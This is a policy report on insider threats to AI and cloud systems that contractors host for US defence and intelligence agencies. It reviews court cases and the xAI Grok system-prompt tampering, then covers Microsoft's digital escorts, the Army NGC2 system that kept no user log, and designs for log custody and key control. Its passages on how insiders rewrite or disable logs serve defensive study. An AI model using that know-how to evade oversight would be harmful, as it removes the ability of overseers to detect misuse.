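Opexus dismissed the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Department of Justice's indictment describes the next hour. By about 4:50 p.m. the company had disabled Sohaib's Windows account and network connection, and he tried to get back in but failed. Muneeb still had access, and told his brother so at 4:55. At 4:56 he locked other users out of an agency's database and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

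After Sohaib's trial, the department described the deletions as lasting "several hours". The indictment's times are more specific, and the longer period may include Muneeb's other actions that evening. CyberScoop reported allegations that Muneeb also deleted a Homeland Security database, copied more than 1,800 EEOC files, and stole tax records with personal information on at least 450 people.

The brothers then tried to hide the evidence. They allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear system logs, according to the charges in the Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. They also overlooked that the video software was still recording after the dismissal meeting, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026).

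Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm. The court had planned to sentence Sohaib on 9 September. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December but doesn't specify which brother it is for.

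In a letter for the Senate HELP Committee (2026), its chairman, Bill Cassidy, asked Opexus why it had not cut off both men's access at once and whether it had recovered the databases. He noted that several agencies had temporarily lost the systems they use to answer public-records requests. Opexus says it helped customers restore their data. The company was also certified under FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, which requires companies to have a screening policy. Opexus had such a policy, but the twins passed its screening.

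This case is the closest parallel to an insider at the company that hosts an agency's AI system. The document libraries a model draws on are also databases, and its logs often are too. An administrator with Muneeb's permissions could delete them just as quickly.

### The manager who investigated his own leak

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and some of its allies. He had very broad access to Trenchant's secure network. He had previously worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, so he must have passed demanding government vetting.

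Between 2022 and 2025 Williams copied at least eight components of these tools to a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker, which advertised that its customers included the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. Trenchant learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, and put Williams in charge of finding out how. According to prosecutors, another employee was blamed while Williams went on selling. The FBI interviewed Williams several times before he confessed in the summer of 2025. He pleaded guilty that October to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

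Like a set of model weights, a hacking tool is a file that is expensive to make and that a buyer can use without the company's help. Williams did not need to exploit a weakness in the network because he was allowed to handle the files. His seniority probably protected him too, since few employees would question the head of the division about a portable drive. His case makes Anthropic's recommendation that AI companies guard against insiders up to the chief executive seem less odd.

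### A clearance on loan

John Allen Kurrle Jr., 62, worked for a defence contractor and had a top-secret clearance. He pleaded guilty to letting other people apply for jobs under his name, in a scheme that placed remote workers for North Korea's benefit, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026). The applicants sent at least 88 applications, many to government contractors, and received nine offers between June and October 2025, with salaries from $120,000 to $190,000.

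One offer came from a company in Ventura, California, which needed a software engineer to work on a generative AI project for part of the US military. The company sent a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia, where he kept such laptops running so that the real workers could control them from abroad. It paid the new employee almost $2,200 for 32 hours of induction. It then held a video call to confirm that he was entitled to work in the United States, and saw a man who clearly wasn't 62 and didn't look like Kurrle. The company dismissed the employee before he did any work on the military contract.

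The scheme was otherwise not very successful. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Kurrle accepts that North Korea probably benefited but says he didn't know of the connection at the time. He faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and the court plans to sentence him on 28 January 2027.

Minh Vong also let people in China do remote software work in his name, including for government agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The Department's *New Jersey Man Pleads Guilty to Participating in Scheme to Generate Revenue* describes an earlier North Korean scheme in which workers using stolen identities were hired by companies that included a defence contractor.

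Kurrle's clearance made things worse. It was genuine, so a check of government records would have confirmed it, and it made his name more attractive to the employers with the most to lose. But a clearance doesn't show who is actually doing the work. An AI company that hires remotely for agency work could cheaply remove most of this risk by meeting each new employee in person and handing them their laptop.

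### AI secrets copied from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the systems that let thousands of chips train AI models together, so he was allowed to read confidential documents about Google's chips, its network hardware and the software that coordinates them. Google had its own security checks and monitoring, but his job did not require a government security clearance, which Ding, as a Chinese citizen, could not normally have obtained.

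From May 2022 Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. This evaded software meant to detect company files leaving the network. Over about a year he took more than a thousand files. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

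Google's monitoring detected a later upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned soon afterwards. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company, Google locked his laptop and searched his past network activity. It found the earlier uploads only then. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

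Ding took designs and know-how, and the charges did not concern model weights. Limits on outgoing data barely slow this kind of theft, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and former OpenAI engineer, with a much less sophisticated attempt to obtain a company's secrets. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter one executive conference room or attend meetings there. These meetings often covered confidential research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Little is publicly known about how OpenAI vetted him.

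Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the room. They concluded it had been there about two days. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) identified the hardware as a circuit board that sells for $13.99.

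Prosecutors allege that Alfozan came back on 5 October and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag in a printer room and found a second encrypted recorder next to his wallet. Some press accounts say the FBI carried out this search. He collected the bag from lost property and reported cash, a credit card and earphones missing, but not the recorder. Prosecutors also say that someone using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build such a device and encrypt its memory card.

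OpenAI said it had used its own models to help work out where the device came from. *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a company statement that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. TechSpot reported that OpenAI disabled his access gradually while it investigated, whereas Opexus had needed to cut off access at once. Immediate removal protects the systems but also warns the suspect, and OpenAI had to weigh the risk of warning him against what he might do while he still had access.

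The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The single charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison. Senior officials spoke of foreign threats when they announced the case, but the complaint doesn't allege spying.

Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail because he might flee. Prosecutors said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and that the Saudi government had booked the flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had also offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. On 24 November Tse decided to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

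The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation isn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial should start in January 2027. The case so far shows that someone put a recorder in a room where OpenAI's leaders met, but not who did it or why.

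### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

Employees at xAI twice changed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok, while it was in use, by altering its system prompt (its standing instructions) without permission. No court has dealt with either case, so the facts come from xAI and from users.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change.

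On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the instructions for xAI's Grok account, which answers questions on X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. It did not name the person responsible, so their motive and vetting are unknown. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

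Users discovered both changes because they were conspicuous. An instruction to play down one country's missile programme whenever an analyst asked about it would have been much harder to notice, especially on a secret network, where far fewer people see the answers and they can't post odd ones online. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract two months after the May incident, though nothing suggests that the version the Pentagon now uses has the same weakness.

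### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a rough judgement of whether three common safeguards would have stopped each act. "Two-person control" here means a rule that the software enforces, so nobody can skip it.

| Act | Legal position | Clearance requirement | Two-person control | Prompt removal of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden copied NSA files | Charged, never tried | No; he had one | Probably, for bulk copying | No; he still worked there |
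| Martin took secrets home | Guilty plea | No; he had one | Partly; not for papers he could carry out | No; he still worked there |
| Akhters obtained a password | Muneeb's guilty plea; Sohaib's conviction | Probably; their record would have appeared | Probably, if the approver wasn't the other twin | No; this came before the dismissal |
| Muneeb Akhter deleted databases | Guilty plea | Probably, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |
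| Williams sold hacking tools | Guilty plea | No; he had passed government vetting | Probably, with an approver outside his division | Partly; it would have stopped the later sales |
| Kurrle lent his identity | Guilty plea | No; it helped the scheme | It would have limited the damage | Yes; the company did this |
| Ding copied Google's secrets | Convicted | Yes; he was not eligible | Unlikely; he was allowed to read the files | No; he had already copied most of them |
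| Employees changed Grok's instructions | No charges | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Alfozan allegedly planted a recorder | Charged, pleaded not guilty | Yes; he was not eligible | No | No |

A clearance requirement is least effective against the kind of insiders who have done the most harm to intelligence agencies. It would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, but only because they were foreign citizens, as are many honest engineers at American AI companies. The Akhters' case is a better argument for government vetting, or at least for background checks that go back more than seven years.

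Two-person control looks the most useful of the three for protecting weights, instructions and logs, but it also depends most on how it is set up. xAI had a review process that somebody could bypass. Williams could have pressured a subordinate to approve his copying, and if the NSA's account is right, Snowden could have approved some of his own requests with his colleague's password. The Akhters are an extreme example of why a computer should choose the second approver, since each would probably have approved anything the other asked for.

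Removing access promptly prevents little besides revenge after a dismissal, but it takes almost no effort. Opexus had removed one twin's access by 4:50, and doing the same for the other would have saved about 96 databases. For an agency's AI system, the host would need to disable every form of access the person has, including shared administrator passwords and automated programs that run under the person's name.

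### No known theft of an agency's model

None of these cases involved a contractor's employee stealing or altering a model that a company ran for a defence or intelligence agency, and no such case is widely known. Kurrle's case comes closest, because a stranger using his name got as far as the induction for a military AI project. Alfozan worked for a company that supplies the Pentagon, but OpenAI has found no sign that he took a model. The changes at xAI affected the public version of Grok, before the Pentagon bought it.

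However, insiders have already done, in separate cases, most of what someone would need to do to steal or sabotage an agency's model. Snowden and Martin took secret files out of an agency's buildings, and Williams copied valuable software from a secure network and sold it. Muneeb Akhter destroyed government data on a contractor's servers. Employees at xAI changed what a model told its users.

### What an empty record can prove

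Contractors have run frontier models on American secret networks only since late 2024. Insider cases often take longer than that to come to light. Ding had been copying files for 19 months before Google questioned him, Williams sold tools for about three years, and Martin took papers home for well over a decade. If somebody copied a model from a secret network in 2025, it would not be surprising if the public had not heard of it by December 2026.

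If each such incident had a one-in-five chance of becoming public within two years, the chance of hearing about none in that time would be about 51% if three had happened and about 11% if ten had. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but on that assumption the lack of public reports is moderate evidence against a large number of incidents and very weak evidence against a few.

An agency has good reasons to keep an incident quiet. A trial can force prosecutors to choose between revealing secrets and dropping charges, though US law lets judges limit what becomes public. Withdrawing the person's clearance and repairing the system may seem safer than prosecuting. A company that hopes to win its next contract also has a motive to let an employee resign quietly. Even when a case reaches court, the final charge may be much narrower than the original suspicion, as it was for Martin.

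Courts also see a disproportionate number of careless insiders. The Akhters left a recording running, Kurrle's stand-in on a video call was a visibly younger man, and the second recorder at OpenAI was in a bag with a wallet. Someone who planted a backdoor during training and never attracted attention by using it might not appear in any court record. The cases are therefore better evidence of which crude methods work than of what a skilled insider could do.

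Investigators' priorities also affect which cases are on record. INSA cites a review of 865 cases of Chinese espionage, economic espionage and illegal technology exports, over 60 of which involved Chinese universities or professors. The review is useful for studying how China obtains technology, but it can't show how the risk from Chinese nationals compares with the risk from anyone else, because it was not designed to count cases involving other people.

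Nobody can work out from these cases how likely a given employee is to turn against an agency. There are only a handful of famous cases over 13 years, while nearly a million contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting. Almost everyone who can reach secret files has a clearance, so almost everyone who steals them will have one too, however good the vetting is. The Snowden and Martin cases therefore don't show that clearances don't work. A fair test would require knowing how many of the people the government refused would have stolen files if they had been given access.

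## Investigations of contractor access and logs in working systems

An insider can be prosecuted only if somebody notices what they did, and when a contractor runs the system, that depends on who can enter it and who keeps the logs. In 2025, journalists and an Army official revealed that some customers and suppliers could see little of what happened in their systems. Engineers in China had been helping to maintain Pentagon clouds without senior officials' knowledge. The Army could not tell what users of a new command system were doing, and Microsoft learned from a newspaper how an Israeli intelligence unit was using its servers. Nobody has publicly shown that a contractor's employee stole or sabotaged anything in these systems. The systems were general clouds and data platforms, but agencies run their AI models on the same kind of platform.

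### One support request at Microsoft

In July 2025 the news outlet ProPublica described how Microsoft had supported the Pentagon's cloud for nearly ten years. The systems held Level 4 and 5 data, which is sensitive but unclassified. The Pentagon allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data, but Microsoft relied on engineers all over the world, so it used Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, to enter commands for the foreign engineers.

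If part of the cloud develops a fault, an engineer in China might file an online ticket to take the job, which an escort in the United States then picks up. The two meet on a Microsoft Teams video call, where the engineer briefly explains the task, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find the cause of the fault. The engineer then sends the commands, and the escort pastes them into the federal cloud after limited inspection. Because an American entered the commands, Microsoft said that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems".

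The arrangement was weakest when the escort decided whether to paste the engineer's commands. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on it, wrote that if a script (a file of commands that run together) was called "fix_servers.sh" but actually did something malicious, the escort would have no idea. Someone who knew the system could open the file and question a line that creates a new account or sends data to an outside address. An escort who can't read the script can judge it only by its name, which the engineer may have chosen.

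Employers seem to have chosen escorts mainly for their clearances. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied them, advertised an escort job in January 2025 starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred". "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. The escort expected somebody to catch a malicious update eventually, but didn't know whether that would happen before it did damage. Insight Global said it checked applicants' technical abilities and trained them.

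Two people took part in every change, as in two-person control, but often only one of them understood the change. NIST, the federal standards body, had already addressed this problem for maintenance inside government offices by recommending that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign technicians be "technically qualified".

Microsoft had reasons for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, the manager who presented it to officials, recalled that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud directly, but he thought the extra labour costs would make the cloud too expensive for the government. Erickson added that only the people who worked on an underlying cloud service would know how to fix its faults. Agencies that use AI may face the same difficulty, because the few engineers who understand a new model's faults may be on a research team without clearances.

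Microsoft told ProPublica that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and that automated tools checked code. It also had an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States looked at requests, but declined to explain how this worked. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the scheme, said that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, leaving minimal risk. Erickson claimed less, saying that an escort can't stop a foreign developer from doing bad things but provides "a recording and a witness".

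A recording helps only if a competent person reads it. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. If there were 300 requests of 100 commands each, and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each command, the review would take 250 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Those three inputs are guesses, but if they are roughly right, Microsoft could probably have afforded to have an expert read everything the team pasted for engineers in China.

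### Why the Pentagon's checks missed the escorts

Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company gave the Pentagon's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who requested access. It did not mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could work for a staffing company. DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts, and blamed officials' failure to ask Microsoft "the perfect question".

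DISA had received a more direct warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people connected to the company. The office closed the case that August and passed the information to DISA's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts the next year, a DISA spokesperson at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of them.

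The government also relies on outside assessors to check cloud companies, but each company hires and pays its own assessor. Microsoft, which used a firm called Kratos, said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the government approved what Microsoft paid Kratos to recommend. Kratos "vehemently denies" this.

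Federal reviewers can find it hard to insist on better information even when they know it is missing. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that reviewers of a large Microsoft cloud product complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". For years Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. The reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway.

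### New limits on foreign support staff

Microsoft announced on 18 July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon work, according to The Japan Times (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts. The day before, Senator Cotton (2025) had written to Hegseth that the arrangement "technically meets" the citizenship requirement, which suggests that the requirement itself was inadequate. Senator Shaheen (2025) questioned whether the Pentagon was fully applying the procurement safeguards that Congress had already passed.

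In August, Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, which ProPublica explained is milder than a notice that can lead to the end of a contract. He also required a new outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". The Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked about the audit and investigation in December. It has apparently not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether any engineer abused the arrangement.

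New Pentagon rules in September restricted work on its clouds to staff from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the relevant system. Cloud companies must now keep logs that identify the escort, the person escorted and that person's country, and that record the commands run and settings changed. Requiring qualified escorts probably does more to prevent sabotage than restricting staff by country, since a disloyal engineer can come from anywhere. But according to ProPublica's summary of the rules, the company still keeps the log of its own staff's work.

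Congress turned the ban into law in December 2025. It covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it includes indirect access, so contractors can no longer get around it by using escorts. Published summaries differ on whom it bars. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) refers to citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) refers to people physically located there. The difference matters for a Chinese citizen who works for Microsoft in Ireland, or an American who works in Shanghai. The law also requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts and to brief Congress by June 2026, then every year for three years.

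On 30 June 2026, DISA issued a stricter version of its guide for cloud companies. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by a firm that helps companies to comply, interprets it as allowing escorts only for physical visits, such as cleaning and deliveries, and as requiring anyone who runs commands, sees protected information or provides technical support to meet the personnel requirements themselves. If InfusionPoints is right, even engineers in friendly countries will not be allowed to work under escort. The change will probably take time, because the firm expects companies to list unqualified staff in a remediation plan and agree interim access with officials.

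### An Army system without a user log

Microsoft had audit logs, but in September 2025 an Army official warned that a prototype command system kept no record of what its users did.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and gives them live data. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) announced on 18 July that the $100 million contract had gone to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies were partners. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

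In a memo of 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify the software's security.

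Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua attributed this to a lack of role-based access control, which gives each kind of user only the permissions their work requires. The system kept no log of users' actions, so a supply clerk could presumably have opened an intelligence report without anyone knowing.

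Applications from other companies added to the risk. The platform hosted some that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws for the Army to assess. Chiulli thought an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without being detected. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's warnings about insider threats and a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

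Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement may be true, but it doesn't address Chiulli's point about how the whole system controlled and recorded access. When several contractors build a system together, each can be right about its own part even if nobody logs what users do across the whole system.

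Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Army officials said they had fixed the problems immediately, according to dev.ua. An exercise with the system went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Permissions are often quick to fix because an administrator can change them without rebuilding the software. But a log turned on in September wouldn't show whether anyone had copied files in August, before the system recorded users' actions.

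The Army has since tightened its checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during tests. Code scans can find flaws in an application, but they can't show whether an administrator opened a file without a good reason. In June, the Army put Anduril in charge of the shared data layer, with Palantir still a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast.

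Chiulli's memo was much blunter than anything an outside assessor is known to have written about digital escorts. This may be partly because Chiulli worked for the customer, while Microsoft paid its assessor.

### What Microsoft could see of an Israeli unit's cloud

Microsoft faced a different problem with the Israeli military, whose secret data it stored and had promised not to look at. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was keeping large numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian had investigated jointly with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to The Jerusalem Post. Members of the unit reportedly described their goal as "a million calls an hour", according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.

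Microsoft announced a review on 15 August because its terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had not opened any of the Israeli defence ministry's content. They had instead read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These included information about how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. Smith said the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report. No one can tell from storage totals alone whose calls a file contains or what an analyst did with it.

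In September, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. By then Unit 8200 had moved its data elsewhere, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*. If so, the unit lost those services but kept its data.

Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". An insider can break those commitments, and Smith did not say whether Microsoft's administrators had the technical means to read the files.

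Microsoft learned a lot without opening a file, which might worry any intelligence agency that uses a commercial cloud. A sudden rise in storage or computing use can reveal that an agency has begun a large project, and sometimes which country its data is kept in. Microsoft could also decide on its own to switch services off, and the Pentagon worries about companies having similar power over model updates. But a company that can't see what its customer is doing can't easily enforce its own rules, and Microsoft might never have opened the review without the journalists' sources.

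### Who should hold which logs

Nobody can properly audit a contractor that can edit the only record of its own acts. But an agency that shares all its logs with contractors reveals what its analysts are working on. It can avoid both problems by dividing the logs according to what they record. The table shows one possible division for an AI system.

| Log | Who should hold a protected copy | What others should receive |
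|---|---|---|
| Contractor administrators' logins, commands, permission changes and copying of weights | Agency | Host or integrator: a copy of its own staff's records |
| Analysts' questions, the model's answers and documents opened | Agency, outside the analysts' own unit | Developer: nothing by default |
| Changes to models, filters and standing instructions, with approvals | Agency and developer | Host: what it needs to check the files |
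| Requests to use encryption keys | Agency | Host: its own requests |
| Totals of storage, computing and requests | Agency and host | Developer: what billing requires |

The log of administrators' actions is the most important one to take out of the contractor's sole control. The contractor still needs a copy, because it knows things about its staff that the agency doesn't, such as who has just had a dispute with a manager. Some civilian agencies already ask for part of this log. In *IS 0100 Cloud Security Requirements*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, expects cloud providers to give its auditors records of when somebody asked to remove an administrator's access and when the removal took place. An auditor could use these records to find a delay like the one that left Muneeb Akhter connected to Opexus's databases after his dismissal.

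Access logs can be sensitive even if they contain none of the users' questions, because they show which accounts are active, when, and on which systems. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), a House proposal that was an early version of the ban on foreign access, listed access logs among the technical details it would protect.

Developers sometimes need to know what went wrong with their model. The agency can often send them the error message and the time it occurred, or reproduce the fault with a made-up question. If the fault appears only with secret documents, a cleared engineer can examine the relevant log entries on the agency's system, which should record that access.

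### Making a log hard to rewrite

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or remove old ones. One common method links the entries with a hash function, which also produces the fingerprints in signed model files. The system calculates the fingerprint of the first entry, then combines each fingerprint with the next entry to calculate a new one. If *e* is an entry, *h* a fingerprint and *H* the hash function, each step is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), so every fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries.

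If an insider changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, fingerprints 400 to 1,000 no longer match. But someone who controls the logging computer can recalculate those 601 fingerprints in a fraction of a second, so the method gives little protection unless someone else holds a recent fingerprint. If the system sends the latest fingerprint to the agency every minute, a host's administrator can secretly alter only the entries made since the last fingerprint arrived.

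The fingerprints would show that somebody had tampered with the log, but the agency would need a full copy to recover the original entries. Fingerprints also can't make a system record something, so they would have been no use on the Army prototype, which didn't log users' actions. The log should also include the text of any script an escort runs, because an entry that records only the name "fix_servers.sh" can be accurate without showing an investigator what the script did.

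An administrator may also turn off the logging. The agency can detect this by numbering the entries and having the system send a test message every few seconds, so that a missing entry or test message sets off an alarm. Someone then has to respond quickly, including at night.

### Keeping the log out of the host's reach

Separate custody means that the agency stores its copy of the log on a system where the host's administrators have no accounts. Each entry should go there as soon as it is created, preferably over a one-way link of the kind RAND recommends. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in an hour, so a nightly copy would give an insider too much time to delete entries first.

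Separate custody transfers some of the risk to the agency's own administrators. Snowden was a contractor's employee, but he administered an agency's network. An agency that hires a company to keep its logs should make sure that the same company, or a subsidiary, doesn't also run the AI system. It should also limit what any one person can do. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) already requires this for the portal through which agencies manage their clouds. DISA's broader *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) doesn't cover systems above Secret, so agencies that run top-secret models need other rules.

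The agency itself may also misuse the system. Its managers then have a motive to ignore or delete the analysts' logs, which the contractor can't see. An inspector general could hold another copy of the logs and investigate without showing the analysts' secret questions to the company. This works only if the inspector general is willing to act. DISA's inspector general received a detailed complaint about escorts and referred it to the managers of the agency that had been approving Microsoft's plans.

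### Encryption keys that the agency keeps

An agency can also keep the key to its stored data. The host encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key held in a device that the agency controls. To open the file, the host's system must send that device a request to decrypt the data key. The device logs the request, and the agency can refuse it. An administrator who steals a disk cannot read the files on it. At the end of a contract, the agency can destroy the master key, which makes any encrypted copies the host still has unreadable.

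This protects stored data much better than data in use. While the model generates an answer, the analyst's question and the reports the search found are normally readable in the computer's memory, like the weights, and an administrator may be able to copy them. Confidential computing reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Keys don't hide how much data a customer stores or when it uses the service, which is the kind of information Microsoft's reviewers relied on in the Israeli case. They also don't stop the host from switching off the machines, and they can make the service less reliable. The model's document library becomes unreadable if the agency's device fails, and the data is lost for good if the agency loses the master key. The agency therefore needs a backup device, which gives another group of administrators access to the key.

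Some cloud companies sell "customer-managed" keys but keep the device that stores them in their own data centre, where their staff maintain it. The agency should find out who can update the device's software. It should also check the device's log for unusual requests, since a busy AI system can produce thousands of legitimate ones a day. A request to unlock a whole document library at three in the morning, for example, should be confirmed by phone before a key is released.

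## Audits and studies of insider-threat programmes

Tamper-proof logs help only if someone notices the suspicious entries. A cleared company's insider-threat programme is responsible for this, while the agency's own programme monitors contractor staff on the agency's networks. Auditors have examined several of these programmes since 2022 and found serious gaps. But they mainly checked whether the programmes followed the rules, and there is much less public evidence on whether the programmes catch anyone.

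### Audits of two departments

The Energy Department is a useful comparison for AI because private companies run its nuclear weapons sites. The department set up its insider-threat programme in 2014. More than eight years later, it still had not implemented seven required measures, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), although outside reviewers had given it nearly 50 findings and recommendations. There are 26 minimum standards in all, according to NY1's *Watchdog urges Energy Dept to improve nuclear security protections* (2023).

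GAO partly blamed the way the department had organised the work. The senior official in charge worked in the security office, while the incident analysts worked in the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Energy Secretary. The department had not clearly defined the contractors' duties or budgeted money specifically for the contractor-run sites to carry them out. NASA, one of the outside reviewers, stopped its review in 2021 and left the partnership the next year, about three years early. According to NY1, it complained of a "lack of information and responsiveness".

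The department took ten years to give its contractors clear instructions, which came when it rewrote its order on the programme in December 2024. The new instructions are much more detailed, and the analysts now report to the senior official. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, but was still waiting to see whether the department would track reviewers' findings properly and give the programme enough staff and money.

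DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) found that serious incidents at the Pentagon often went unreported. Each part of the department has a hub that must report such incidents to a central analysis centre within DCSA. The Pentagon's inspector general examined 215 incidents from five hubs and found that the hubs should have reported 200 of them. They reported 115, taking between one day and more than two years, and never reported the other 85. The Pentagon had set no deadline and had no system for checking that the hubs reported incidents.

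Missing reports are a particular problem with contractors' employees, who may work for several agencies in turn. If an Army hub does not report its concerns about an engineer, the Navy may later give that engineer an administrator's account.

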